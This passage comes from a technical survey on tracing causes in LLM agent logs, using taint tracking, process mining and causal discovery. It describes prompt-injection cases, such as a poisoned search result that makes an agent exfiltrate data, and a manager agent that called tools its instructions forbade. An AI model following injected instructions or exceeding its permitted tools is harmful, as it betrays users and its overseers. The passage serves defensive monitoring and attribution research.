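Other researchers keep the excess links and filter them later. *SLEUTH* (Hossain, Milajerdi and colleagues, 2018) tags data by trustworthiness and confidentiality. By default, an output takes the lowest trust and the highest confidentiality of any of its inputs. This rule marks too much as suspect but keeps every dependency in the log. *SLEUTH* then searches only from suspicious events, and in one case reduced 38.5 million events to a graph of 130.

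### The context window recreates the problem

Dividing a browser's run into passes of its loop works because most passes handle unrelated events. An agent also runs in a loop, but each pass starts from a context that may contain everything the agent has read and done so far. Each pass may therefore depend on every earlier one, so treating passes as separate units removes none of the 4,950 candidate arrows between 100 tool calls.

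Starting a new context removes candidate arrows. Suppose a customer-service agent handles 20 tickets with five tool calls each. In one long context, all 4,950 candidate arrows remain. If each ticket has its own context, and the agent carries nothing between tickets through files, memory or a shared database, only the 10 pairs of calls within each ticket remain, or 200 in total.

AgentLoupe uses a similar division, giving each independent prompt a new label and recording a link to the old one. The new label does not remove earlier text from the model's context. If that text is still there, it can affect what the agent does, so an investigator has to follow the link.

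Compacting a context does not solve the problem either, because the summary may depend on any of the text it replaced, and any later action may depend on the summary.

Hossain and colleagues' conservative rule would be nearly useless for an agent with a long context, because after the agent read one untrusted web page, every later action would count as untrusted, including actions unrelated to the page. Narrowing down the dependencies requires some evidence about which text the model used.

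### Tracking data into each argument

Tracing each argument of a tool call separately can narrow the possible dependencies. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) records each argument's name, its value, the earlier steps it came from, and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it.

Suppose the refund agent has ten earlier items in its context and makes a payment with three arguments. It copied the order number from the ticket, derived the amount from the order record, and generated a short note with no stated source. There are 30 possible arrows from the ten items to the three arguments, but labeling each argument as copied, derived or generated, along with any stated source, reduces them to two.

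These labels, however, are declared edges. Sequeira and colleagues get them by adding instructions to the agent's system prompt and extra fields to each tool, and they do not fully trust the agent's answers. An investigator can check a "copied" label by looking for the value in the named source, but has no equally simple check for a "generated" label. The added instructions also become part of the agent's context, so they could change what it does.

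Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful attacks on two public benchmarks while allowing about 95% of legitimate runs. These results are for the whole system, which could perform well even if some source labels were wrong. The labels also show only where an action's arguments came from, so they could miss the influence of an email that persuaded the agent to make a payment but supplied none of the payment details.

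### Influence without copied text

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that also tries to detect this kind of influence. It looks for paths from sources, such as web pages or emails, to sinks, which are tool calls with serious effects, such as sending a message or running code. Like AgentLoupe, it stores labels with saved data, so it can link a document that an agent saves to memory in one session to its use in another session days later.

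When the agent calls a sink, NeuroTaint first looks for content from the source in the call's arguments. It has four tests, from the strictest to the loosest:

1. **Planted token.** The software adds a unique code to the source when the agent reads it, then looks for the code in the arguments.
2. **Shared wording.** The software measures how much of the shorter text also appears, in the same order, in the longer one. A score of 0.15 is usually enough.
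3. **Similar meaning.** A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the software measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. The usual threshold is 0.60, with 0.85 for text from memory.
4. **Similar meaning in one part.** The software repeats the third test on small pieces of the source, in case one important sentence is buried in a long page.

The second test is very permissive. If the software counted in words, a 20-word email that shared only three words with a web page, in the same order, would reach the threshold. The first test has to run while the agent is working, so it can't be used on an existing log.

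If none of the tests finds anything, NeuroTaint uses a language model as a judge. It gives the judge the original context and a copy in which neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", replaces the source. The judge predicts whether the agent would still make the same call. If the judge predicts that it would not, NeuroTaint records that the source influenced the decision.

In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, an agent would normally pass its search results to a tool that runs code. A poisoned search result contains an instruction to send everything to an outside address first, and the agent does so. The instruction's text does not appear in what the agent sends, so the evidence is the judge's prediction that the agent would not have sent anything without the instruction.

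#### How well it works

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, the source was supposed to influence the sink. They measured performance with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of reported links that are correct) with recall (the share of correct links that the method finds).

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
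| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |
| Flagging every scenario | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 |

FIDES is an earlier system that tracks labels and relies mainly on whether a known path connects a source to a sink. It was a weak comparison here, since it did worse than a method that flags everything (the last row, a simple calculation). This was partly because FIDES flagged nothing in four of the frameworks. On two older benchmarks, which test only whether an agent did something unsafe, the two systems scored almost the same.

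NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 real links. It missed ten of these usually because the agent had reworded the text several times or stored it in memory, leaving too little similarity to the original. The other three were among the 40 cases that went to the judge, which got 37 right. Most of the 16 false alarms came from scenarios where the agent's output was about the same topic as the source, or where the model could already have known the information.

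Cai and colleagues labeled a scenario positive if they had designed it so that the source should influence the sink, whether or not removing the source would have changed what the agent did. This labeling matters more with stronger models, which more often ignore malicious instructions. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent instead of GPT-4.1 mini, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547. Some of the links counted as missed probably came from attacks that never worked, and recall does not separate these from real misses.

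The judge's answer is also only a prediction, since nobody re-runs the agent with the changed context. Cai and colleagues warn against reading the judge's reported confidence as a calibrated probability. The comparison may also miss indirect influence. If the agent summarised a malicious page before acting on it, replacing the page leaves the summary in the context, and the judge may reasonably predict that the agent would act the same way. The judge's estimate is then closer to the page's direct effect than its total effect.

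Like the but-for test, removing one source at a time fails when either of two sources would be enough to cause the action. If two web pages contain the same malicious instruction, the agent would probably still follow it with either page removed. A judge that predicted this correctly would conclude that neither page caused the action.

In the refund run, NeuroTaint could reach a wrong conclusion even if every test worked as designed. If an investigator treated the fraud check as a source and the escalation as a sink, NeuroTaint could link them just because the agent's note mentions the fraud score, without consulting the judge. The link would correctly show where the words in the note came from, but the decision to escalate did not depend on the score. NeuroTaint could not have tested the suspicion as a source, because it was never in the log.

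## Inferring structure from many runs with process mining and causal discovery

A single run gives only one value for each variable, but hundreds of stored runs show how those values vary. In some, the agent may have skipped the fraud check or taken two steps in the opposite order. Process mining uses this variation to build a model of the process from time-stamped event sequences, while causal discovery uses it to infer a causal graph from statistical patterns. Neither method changes anything in the agent, so both depend on assumptions about why the runs differ.

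### Building a directly-follows graph

Process mining starts from an event log, a table with one row per event. Each row needs a case (for an agent, usually the run), an activity and a time. Sorting each case's rows by time gives its sequence of activities.

Suppose the refund agent looks up the customer's order and the shop's policy in separate steps. Four runs might look like this:

1. ticket, order, policy, pay
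2. ticket, order, policy, fraud check, escalate
3. ticket, order, policy, fraud check, pay
4. ticket, policy, order, pay

A directly-follows graph has one node per activity. An arrow from A to B carries the number of times B came immediately after A. The four runs contain 14 such pairs:

| From | To (count) |
|---|---|
| Ticket | Order (3), policy (1) |
| Order | Policy (3), pay (1) |
| Policy | Fraud check (2), order (1), pay (1) |
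| Fraud check | Pay (1), escalate (1) |

The graph contains a path from ticket to order to pay, although the agent looked up the policy in every run. Each arrow depends only on the activity just before it, so the graph allows combinations that never occurred.

The analyst also has to decide which events count as the same activity. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and warned that records with the same structure do not always have the same meaning.

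### When a habit looks like a dependency

The two look-ups are independent, since neither needs the other's result. But a model may have a habit of checking the order first. Suppose it does so in 95 of 100 runs, and the two look-ups are always adjacent. The Heuristics Miner, a standard process-mining algorithm from 2006, scores a possible dependency of B on A as follows:

dependency = (AB − BA) / (AB + BA + 1)

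AB is the number of times B directly follows A, and BA is the number of times A directly follows B. For the look-ups, the score is (95 − 5) / (95 + 5 + 1) = 0.89, close to the maximum of 1. An analyst who kept every arrow above 0.8 would conclude that the policy look-up depends on the order look-up.

More data does not correct a false dependency between two steps, which still scores 0.90 if they occur in one order in 950 runs and in the reverse order in 50. A real dependency that appears in only five runs, always in the same order, scores lower, at 5/6, or about 0.83.

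El Yadouni and Li (2026), in *TraceCompiler*, list three reasons why one call may directly follow another. The second may use a value that the first produced, the agent may have made two independent calls in sequence, or the first may have been a failed attempt. They measured how reliably call order indicates data dependencies in computer-generated travel dialogues. The correct plans are written as code, so the 15,775 true data dependencies are known. Linking each call to the one before it gave an F1 of 0.711. Keeping only the frequent pairs raised this to just 0.712.

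A rule based on the calls' arguments did much better, with a precision of 0.928 and a recall of 0.943. It draws an arrow only if an argument contains a value that could have come from one earlier call and nowhere else. Like Agent-Sentry's source labels, this rule misses results that influenced a decision without supplying a value.

### What process mining has shown about agents

Order graphs are still useful for finding behaviour that a developer did not expect. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, ran a simple calculator application 290 times on the same input, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. The application had a manager, an agent that broke the expression into steps, and an agent that did the arithmetic with tools. Fournier et al. defined each activity as an agent's name plus a tool's name, so the graph showed which agent called which tool.

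Fournier and colleagues distinguish decision points, where the specification calls for a choice, from variation points, where the agent's behaviour varies for no specified reason. The manager's instructions told it to delegate and never to call tools, but in most runs it called them itself. Giving it an explicitly empty list of tools did not fully stop the calls. They stopped after the researchers also rewrote the task and the manager's description. In some runs, the calculating agent used a tool for evaluating parentheses because the model had added parentheses to an input that had none.

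The study also shows how many runs such a graph needs. At one branch, 122 runs gave a margin of error of 5.66 percentage points on the share taking each path. Rare paths require more runs, because the chance of never seeing a path that the agent takes with probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ after n runs. An analyst therefore needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% path at least once. Only 122 of the study's 290 runs reached this branch, so at that rate the researchers would have needed about 420 more runs to get 299 there.

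In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) define an event format for agents that ordinary process-mining tools can read. It has separate events for prompts, model calls, tool calls and handovers between agents. They tried it on 371 cases from a simulated coffee shop run by four agents. For similar orders, the barista agent estimated the preparation time first in 13 cases and skipped the estimate in 4. Of the 18 practitioners who tried the tool, 78% named variants like these among its most valuable findings.

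The format stores the model's reasoning text as an attribute of an event, alongside details such as the token count. An analyst can read the reasoning behind a particular step, but the reasoning is not a node in the graph. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that when the reasoning is missing, an analyst can see that an agent deviated but not why. Their agents all ran on GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, so the field was probably empty in their data.

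### Inferring which steps must come first

In *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to separate habits from requirements in the order of an agent's actions. Their method, BPOP, infers a partial order, a set of rules of the form "A must come before B" that leaves the order of other pairs free. For example, an agent that sets up a cloud server has to create a network first. It can then create a switch and a security group in either order, but it needs both before it can start the server.

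BPOP assumes that each run follows the partial order, with occasional slips. At each step, the frontier is the set of remaining actions whose prerequisites are complete. The probability of the next action is:

P = (1 − ε) × (the action's share of the frontier) + ε / (number of remaining actions)

An action's share is larger if more later work depends on it, and zero if it is outside the frontier. The small number ε allows for mistakes. BPOP samples many candidate partial orders, favouring those that make the recorded runs more probable. By default, it keeps arrows that appear in at least a third of the samples.

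Under this model, a strong habit can still look like a requirement, because BPOP assumes that an agent chooses evenly between equally useful actions. Suppose that ε = 0.01 and that equal amounts of later work depend on each of the two look-ups. Without an arrow between them, either order has a probability of 0.5. With an arrow from the order look-up to the policy look-up, the usual order has a probability of 0.995 and the reverse has 0.005. The 95 usual runs and 5 reversed ones are about 10¹⁸ times more probable with the false arrow than without it. The graph without the arrow fits better only if more than about 13 of the 100 runs reverse the order.

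Li and colleagues tested BPOP on six cloud tasks with 5 to 12 actions each, for which cloud architects had drawn the correct graphs. They varied the diversity of the runs, defined as the share of free pairs that appeared in both orders:

| Diversity | F1 for arrows |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 0.86 |

Elsewhere the paper gives an F1 of 0.95 at full diversity, compared with 0.60 for the Heuristics Miner. Either way, BPOP needs very diverse runs, and the 54 runs by real agents mostly weren't. Diversity was 100% for the simplest task but between 12.5% and 53.3% for the other five. The researchers reached the higher levels by generating artificial runs from the correct graphs. A pair also counts as fully covered after a single reversal, so the 95-to-5 habit would not lower the diversity score.

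BPOP tends to add false arrows more often than it misses correct ones. On a genomics workflow with 41 steps, it found 44 of the 48 correct arrows and added 20 false ones. Li and colleagues consider extra arrows safe because they want to automate the workflow, and an unnecessary arrow only makes it slower. For an investigator, however, 31% of the arrows BPOP drew would point to a false cause.

A correct arrow means only that the task cannot succeed if the steps are reversed, which is a fact about the cloud platform. It does not explain why the model chose an action, and BPOP discards the reasoning text before the analysis begins.

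### Inferring causes from event times

Causal process discovery uses the times of events as well as their order. In *The WHY in Business Processes*, Fournier, Limonad and colleagues (2023) draw an arrow from event A to event B if the time of A determines the time of B. They find these arrows with LiNGAM, an algorithm that can infer the direction of causation from the shape of the random variation.

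For example, suppose step A finishes at 0 or 1 seconds and step B finishes 0 or 1 seconds after A, with each delay equally likely. The best straight-line prediction of B's finish time from A's is always wrong by half a second. The best straight-line prediction of A's from B's is exactly right when B finishes at 0 or 2 seconds, but wrong by half a second when B finishes at 1. The error is independent of A in the first case but depends on B in the second, so LiNGAM concludes that A causes B. If the delays followed a normal distribution, both directions would fit equally well.

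In Fournier and colleagues' main example, a bank accepts a loan, then emails the customer and archives the file. The email and the archiving don't depend on each other. In 9,999 simulated cases, the bank sent the email 7 to 9 seconds after acceptance and archived the file 10 to 12 seconds after acceptance. Two process-mining algorithms, including the Heuristics Miner, drew a chain from acceptance to email to archive. LiNGAM correctly drew separate arrows from acceptance to each of the other two steps. In other simulations, the last two steps happened in reverse order in 3 to 15 cases per log, and the Heuristics Miner still drew the chain.

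The method assumes linear relationships, variation that is not normally distributed, no cycles and no common causes missing from the log. The simulations met all four conditions by design. Fournier and colleagues also applied the method to hospital records of 1,050 patients with suspected sepsis. The method linked registration to two later assessments but did not link the assessments to each other. The correct graph for these records is unknown, so this result is hard to check.

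Most agents take one step at a time, which creates a further problem. If the order look-up takes two seconds longer, the policy look-up starts two seconds later. The timing of the first causes the timing of the second, so an arrow between them would be correct under this definition, even though the agent might have made the same policy look-up whatever the order record contained. The calculator study by Fournier and colleagues built its "causal view" from timestamps in this way, so its arrows are not evidence that one tool's result influenced the choice of the next.

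### Testing for conditional independence

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses the values of variables instead of their times. Each run is a row in a table, and each column is a variable, such as whether the agent ran a fraud check. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Join every pair of variables with a line that has no direction.
2. Remove the line between two variables if they are independent, either overall or among runs with the same values of some other variables. Record which variables were held fixed.
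3. Find places where X and Y both connect to Z but not to each other. If Z was not among the variables held fixed to separate X and Y, draw arrows from both into Z.
4. Add any further arrowheads needed to avoid a cycle or a new pattern of the kind in step 3.

Suppose 100 tickets have odd wording and 100 have ordinary wording. The agent runs a fraud check on 80 of the odd tickets and 20 of the ordinary ones. It escalates 90% of the tickets it checks and 10% of the rest. It therefore escalates 74 of the odd tickets and 26 of the ordinary ones, so wording and escalation are correlated. But among checked tickets, the escalation rate is 90% for both kinds (72 of 80 and 18 of 20), and among unchecked tickets it is 10% for both. The algorithm therefore removes the line between wording and escalation.

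This leaves wording – check – escalation, with no arrowheads. Three graphs fit the data equally well:

- wording → check → escalation
- wording ← check ← escalation
- wording ← check → escalation

Graphs that imply the same independences form an equivalence class, and no amount of data of this kind can distinguish between them. But an agent's log has timestamps, which show that the ticket came before the check and the check came before the escalation, so only the first graph is possible.

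Time order settles the direction of a line between two events, but it can't show that one causes the other. Suppose instead that the check has no effect, and the agent escalates exactly the tickets it finds suspicious. It is suspicious of 80 oddly worded tickets and 20 ordinary ones, and checks 90% of the suspicious tickets and 10% of the others. The log again shows escalation in 90 of the 100 cases with a check and 10 of the 100 without. Check and escalation remain correlated when the wording is held fixed, so the PC algorithm keeps the line between them, and the timestamps turn it into a false arrow from check to escalation.

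The PC algorithm assumes that the data contain every common cause, but this log omits the suspicion. Other discovery methods allow for hidden common causes, but usually leave more arrows undecided. The PC algorithm also assumes that effects do not exactly cancel each other out. Researchers call this assumption faithfulness, but it is unrelated to whether a chain of thought is faithful.

### Assumptions that agent logs break

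Li and colleagues note that causal discovery methods such as PC expect independent samples with a value for every variable. Agent runs often lack some of these values. According to *AgentTrails* (2026), a system for reconstructing provenance from agents' records, the same task can produce different tool orders, repeated calls and different branches. A run without a fraud check, for example, has no fraud score. Dropping such runs leaves only those in which something led the agent to run the check, and these may not represent the rest.

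Loops cause a similar problem. A causal graph can't contain a cycle, so analysts usually "unroll" repeated steps into search 1, search 2 and so on. But search 2 may exist only because search 1 failed, and it may serve different purposes in different runs. El Yadouni and Li compare the arguments of repeated calls. If the arguments change slightly until a call succeeds, the earlier calls were probably retries. If they differ systematically, such as one search per song, the agent probably needed all of them.

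Agents can produce many runs, but each one costs money, and conditional independence tests need a lot of data. Holding ten yes-or-no variables fixed divides the runs into 1,024 groups, so 290 runs would leave most groups empty. With too little data, a test often fails to detect a real dependence, and the PC algorithm then removes a correct line from the causal graph.

Model updates can add false arrows to an inferred causal graph. Suppose an old version of the refund agent ran a fraud check in 90% of cases and escalated 50%, while a new version checks 10% and escalates 10%. Within each version, checking and escalation are unrelated. But in a combined log of 100 runs from each version, the agent escalated 46 of the 100 cases with a check and only 14 of the 100 without. The version is a common cause of checking and escalation, and an analyst who did not record it would find a strong dependence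 between them. Vu and colleagues note that a change to the prompt can also alter an agent's behaviour while the process around it stays the same.

Some developers keep only the logs of failed runs. Suppose a run fails if the agent reads an outdated policy or the wrong order, and each error occurs independently in 100 of 1,000 runs, so that both occur in 10. Among the 190 failed runs, the agent reads the wrong order in 10 of the 100 with an outdated policy and in all 90 of the others. In these logs, reading an outdated policy would seem to protect against reading the wrong order. Keeping only successful runs, as BPOP does, can also distort the results.

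Comparing runs can't reveal an error that occurs in every run. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) compares successful and failed runs to find faults in an agent's instructions, and adds a separate check for defects that appear in every run.

### Checking an inferred graph

One check is to build the graph from some runs and test it on others. For example, before changing an agent's instructions, David and colleagues train a decision tree to predict success or failure from features of the agent's text. They change the instructions only if the tree scores at least 0.6 on a version of F1 in runs it was not trained on. Another check is to resample the log many times, for example by drawing 100 runs at random with replacement, then rebuild the graph from each sample and count how often each arrow appears.

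Both checks can expose a graph that fits only a few unusual runs, but an order graph can pass them even if it contains no causal information. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) built directly-follows graphs from twelve public datasets of agent runs. The graphs reproduced nearly every step of the held-out runs and kept the same structure across data splits. They also rejected at least 99.9% of runs with shuffled steps on the datasets tested.

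On one benchmark, a single graph built from four models' runs fitted each model perfectly. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the order of steps depends more on the tools, tasks and prompts than on the model. They also calculate how many runs are enough to observe every arrow. If there are r arrows, each appears in at least a share p of runs, and δ is the accepted chance of missing one, the number is:

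N = (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

For a coding agent with 51 arrows, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 693 runs. That is enough to find all the arrows in the order graph, but it does not show that any of them are causal. The false arrow between the two look-ups is also stable under resampling. In about 98% of resampled logs, 1 to 10 of the 100 runs reverse the order, so the dependency score stays between 0.79 and 0.97.

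Running several different models makes reversals easier to get, since each may tend to order steps differently. Li and colleagues recommend this, and suggest collecting runs until few new pairs appear in both orders. This works for their purpose, which is to find what a task requires, but mixing models is a mistake when studying what influences one particular agent, just as mixing versions is.

A more demanding check is to set up known relationships between steps and test whether a method recovers them. The refund agent's payment tool could require a code that only the order look-up returns, which creates a real dependency. The system prompt could also tell the agent to look up the order before the policy, which creates a fixed sequence without a dependency between the two. If a method gives both arrows equal confidence, it can't distinguish a dependency from a fixed sequence.

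The planted links should not follow the same rule that the method uses to find links. El Yadouni and Li reported a precision of 0.993 on 563 links in a simulator, but they describe this only as a test of self-consistency because a similar rule had inserted the values. A planted link also tests only one kind of influence. A method that can trace a copied code may still be unable to tell whether a high fraud score led the agent to escalate, since that requires intervening on the score.

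## When unlogged reasoning causes several actions at once

A fraud check and an escalation can occur together because both follow from a suspicion that the log omits. Definite numbers show how badly this can mislead an investigator. Suppose the refund agent is suspicious in half of its runs, and call this variable H. It runs the fraud check (A) with a probability of 0.9 if it is suspicious and 0.1 if it is not. It escalates (B) with a probability of 0.8 if it is suspicious and 0.2 if it is not, whether or not it ran the check. In 1,000 runs, we would expect:

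| Suspicious? | Fraud check? | Runs | Escalations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 450 | 360 | 80% |
| Yes | No | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| No | Yes | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| No | No | 450 | 90 | 20% |

The log has no column for suspicion. It shows that the agent escalated in 370 of the 500 runs with a check (74%) and 130 of the 500 without one (26%). But if a developer forced the agent to run the check every time, it would escalate in 400 of the runs where it was suspicious and 100 of the others, which is 50% of all runs. The rate would also be 50% if the developer forbade the check.

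P(B | A) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

P(B | do(A)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

Here do(A) means that someone sets A from outside. Both lines average the same two escalation rates, but with different weights. Suspicious runs make up 90% of the runs with a check but only 50% of all runs, and forcing a check does not make the agent suspicious.

A different agent could produce the same log without any suspicion if the check itself raised the chance of escalation from 26% to 74%. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (Spirtes, Meek and Richardson, 2013; first published in 1995) uses two correlated variables as its simplest example. Either variable may cause the other, a hidden variable may cause both, or the selection of cases may have created the correlation. More runs would give a more precise estimate of the 48-point gap, but they wouldn't show which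 explanation is right.

### What a complete context blocks

This problem is easier to handle for a language model than for a human decision-maker. The output of a model with fixed weights depends only on its context and a random draw, whereas a doctor may act on something that never entered the patient's notes.

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, turn this into a proof:

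1. If the log is complete, the logged events before a step fix the context.
2. The context fixes the probability of each action, so only the random draw decides between them.
3. The draw is independent of the task's difficulty and of all later randomness.
4. Among runs with the same logged history, the action therefore works like a randomly assigned treatment.

In symbols, for an outcome Y and any action a that the model might take:

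E[Y | history, do(a)] = E[Y | history, a]

The right-hand side needs only logged runs. The proof does not require logged activations, because the model computes them from the context. A suspicion the model doesn't write down can affect a later step only through text it influenced or if the model forms it again from the same context. Holding the context fixed blocks both routes.

Whether this solves the refund problem depends on where the suspicion comes from. If the ticket's wording determines whether the agent becomes suspicious, an investigator can compare runs on the same ticket, and the gap disappears. For a strangely worded ticket, the agent escalates 80% of the time with or without a check. But the model may instead write a chain of thought before acting and, by chance, reach a suspicious conclusion in half of its runs on the same ticket. If that text stays in the context but not in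 the log, then among runs with identical logged histories, the agent still escalates 74% of the time with a check and 26% without one. If the log includes the text, and the text makes the suspicion clear, the investigator can separate the suspicious runs from the others, and the gap disappears again.

### What escapes

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers edited an agent's reasoning to favour its second-choice action. This switched the model's preferred action in every case where its original choice had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. The experiment tested one action at a time, but any text that can change one action can also change several later ones if it stays in the context, even if it is missing from the log. According to *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026), each agent has its own rule for rebuilding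 its context from the visible history, including how far back it looks and what it retrieves or summarises, so agents differ in what they keep.

Compaction causes the same problem when the log does not keep the text the agent dropped. He et al. say that "none" of their three failure modes is confounding, but their appendix describes dropped text as an unmeasured confounder, which is the better description. Reweighting the log cannot correct for it. They found no compaction in their runs. However, their formal history contains only actions and tool outputs, and they used Codex, which stores its reasoning as an encrypted block. If that block returns to the context, two separate runs can match in every visible action and still have different contexts. Restarting from one recorded run avoids this only if the restart restores the block.

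**Several actions in one turn.** A single response can contain reasoning, text and tool calls (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026). Suppose the refund agent requests the fraud check and the escalation in the same response. The model wrote the escalation before the fraud score existed, so the score can't have caused it, even if the log gives the score an earlier timestamp. The reasoning at the start of the response may have caused both calls. The wording of the first call could also affect the second, since the model writes the calls in order. A log should therefore record which calls came from the same response.

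A provider may store notes from earlier sessions on its server and add them to the agent's context. If a note records that a customer has made false claims before, it can lead the agent both to run a check and to escalate. The developer's log would show neither the note nor that the server added it.

The proof assumes fixed weights, but a provider can replace the model without changing its name. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) lists the prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment as the other parts of a deployment. A change to any of them may change the runs, so each needs a version number in the log. The random draws can also be a common cause. The proof requires them to be independent at each step, and a server that reused one seed for every request in a run could break that condition.

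### When every context is unique

Even a perfect log may not contain the runs needed to compare actions. The proof covers only actions that the model might take in a given context, and estimating their effects requires runs in which the model took different actions in that context. Statisticians call this condition overlap, or positivity.

Suppose the log holds 1,000 complete contexts, each from a different ticket. In each context, the agent either ran the check or did not, so the log can't show both the escalation rate with a check and the rate without one. The difference between the two rates therefore can't be calculated for any context. One rate may be missing because the model always acts the same way in that context, or because its action varies but the context occurred only once.

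He and colleagues measured the first problem by restarting a coding agent four to six times from each of 10 points across three runs. The next action varied at five of the 10 points. In one 16-step run, it was the same every time at the earliest point tested but varied at the two later ones. They call the 50% figure an upper bound because they counted any variation as overlap. But they could easily have missed some variation with so few restarts, because an action with a 10% probability fails to appear in six restarts 53% of the time.

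An investigator could deal with unique contexts by holding fewer features fixed. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) simulates a case in which one hidden variable affects the treatment, and each of its values occurs both with and without treatment. Holding many text features fixed still destroys the overlap in the data. For the refund agent, it might be enough to hold fixed whether the wording is odd. But this works only if odd wording captures everything that affects both the check and the escalation, and holding the complete context fixed was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary.

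A large log can also contain too little of the variation needed to separate possible causes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes an attempt to learn from 24,000 agent runs which channels deliver the malicious text that leads to unsafe actions. The runs came from only 300 pairs of tasks, and the analysis could not separate the effects of the benchmark's design from the agents' responses. It therefore could not establish a difference between online services and local sources.

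Overlap gets harder over long runs. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, constructs a corridor with two lanes that look the same. The first "continue" move puts the traveller in an unknown lane, and gates along the way reset the lane. The question is how well a traveller would do by always continuing. At every step, the recorded traveller takes each possible action with a probability of at least 1/6, so overlap looks good. But only runs that never pass a gate carry any information about the answer, and with H now standing for the number of steps, their share is:

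(1/3) × (2/3)^(H−2)

This is about one run in 7 for 4 steps and one in 22,000 for 24 steps. Getting the right answer 90% of the time takes 43 recorded runs in the 4-step corridor and 143,982 in the 24-step one, but seven new runs in which the agent always continues are enough at any length. Jajoo designed the corridor as a worst case, and typical agent logs may be more informative. The same problem could affect a question such as "what if the agent had never run a fraud check in a 24-step case?"

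### The same call for different reasons

Vispute and Kadam base their argument from intent multiplicity on two identical listener checks, one made as part of a list and the other because of an error code. The argument assumes that the saved state includes every model response. Even then, the model may not have stated its reason, the stated reason may be a rationalisation, and the wording will vary too much to compare across runs. They claim that recovery can't in general yield a faithful record in a standard form, not that it is logically impossible.

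The two intents imply different causal graphs. Removing the error code would prevent the listener check in one run but not in the other. In the refund logs, 450 of the 500 fraud checks come from suspicious runs and 50 from other runs, and nothing in an individual call shows which kind of run it came from.

This does not contradict He and colleagues' proof, because the two arguments concern different arrows. Given enough overlap, a complete context lets an investigator estimate what a step caused, but not which part of the context caused the step. If the two database runs had identical contexts after the listener check, the model would have the same probabilities for everything it did next, so the difference in intent could not affect later steps. Intent acts as a hidden common cause only if it left a trace in the context that is missing from the log.

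Stated intents, as in Vispute and Kadam's execution record, would give the refund log an imperfect stand-in for H.

### When a learner can't see what the demonstrator saw

Good predictions do not reveal a hidden common cause. A model trained on the refund logs could predict escalation whenever there was a check and payment whenever there was not, and it would be right 74% of the time. If a developer forced a check in every run, the model would predict escalation every time, but only half the runs would end in escalation.

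Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy a demonstrator's recorded actions, call this failure causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) reports that more information can make a learner perform worse, especially when the information includes the learner's own history. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two well-known cases. A driving system that receives its own speed as input learns that a stopped car stays stopped, and a system that receives its past actions learns to repeat the last one. In the robot system studied in that paper, copying an input was the exact solution to the training problem, so more data would not have prevented the copying.

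Some of these learners see everything the demonstrator saw but rely on the wrong part of it. The refund log is closer to the case where the demonstrator has information the learner lacks. In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim describe a driver who reacts to car horns, copied by a system with cameras but no microphone. Three variables, for traffic in front, behind and to the side, each take the value 0 or 1 at random and together determine whether a horn sounds. A system with all three views can infer whether a horn sounded and match the driver's perfect score of 1. Without the side view, no strategy scores better than 0.5. Missing information therefore limits a learner only if the learner can't reconstruct it.

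Kumor and colleagues turn this into a necessary and sufficient test. For each action, starting from the last, the test requires either that some set of earlier observed variables accounts for every non-causal link between the action and the outcome, or that the action has no effect on the outcome once the learner has taken over the later actions. Applying the test requires a known causal diagram, which an investigator with a log usually lacks.

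It can also show which variables to leave out. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim) simulates a robot in a maze where wind disturbs the robot's compass. The compass correlates with the demonstrator's turns, so an ordinary learner relies on it and hits walls when the wind changes. The paper's two new methods ignore the compass and averaged about 90% of the demonstrator's success rate, while the ordinary methods reached at most 5.6%. Adding a field to an incomplete log can therefore make a causal estimate worse.

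Tagor and colleagues had the right diagram because they built the environment. They also assumed that no direct influence lasts longer than a fixed number of steps. That assumption suits wind and friction better than an agent's context, where a paragraph of early reasoning can affect any later action.

### Two-headed arrows

FCI (Fast Causal Inference) is a relative of the PC algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. It starts with the same independence tests. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, describes an extra round of tests for links that run through hidden variables. FCI then marks the ends of the remaining lines. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) explains the marks:

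| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, directly or indirectly |
| A ↔ B | A hidden variable affects both, and neither causes the other |
| A o→ B | B does not cause A, but A may or may not cause B |
| A o–o B | No claim about whether either causes the other |

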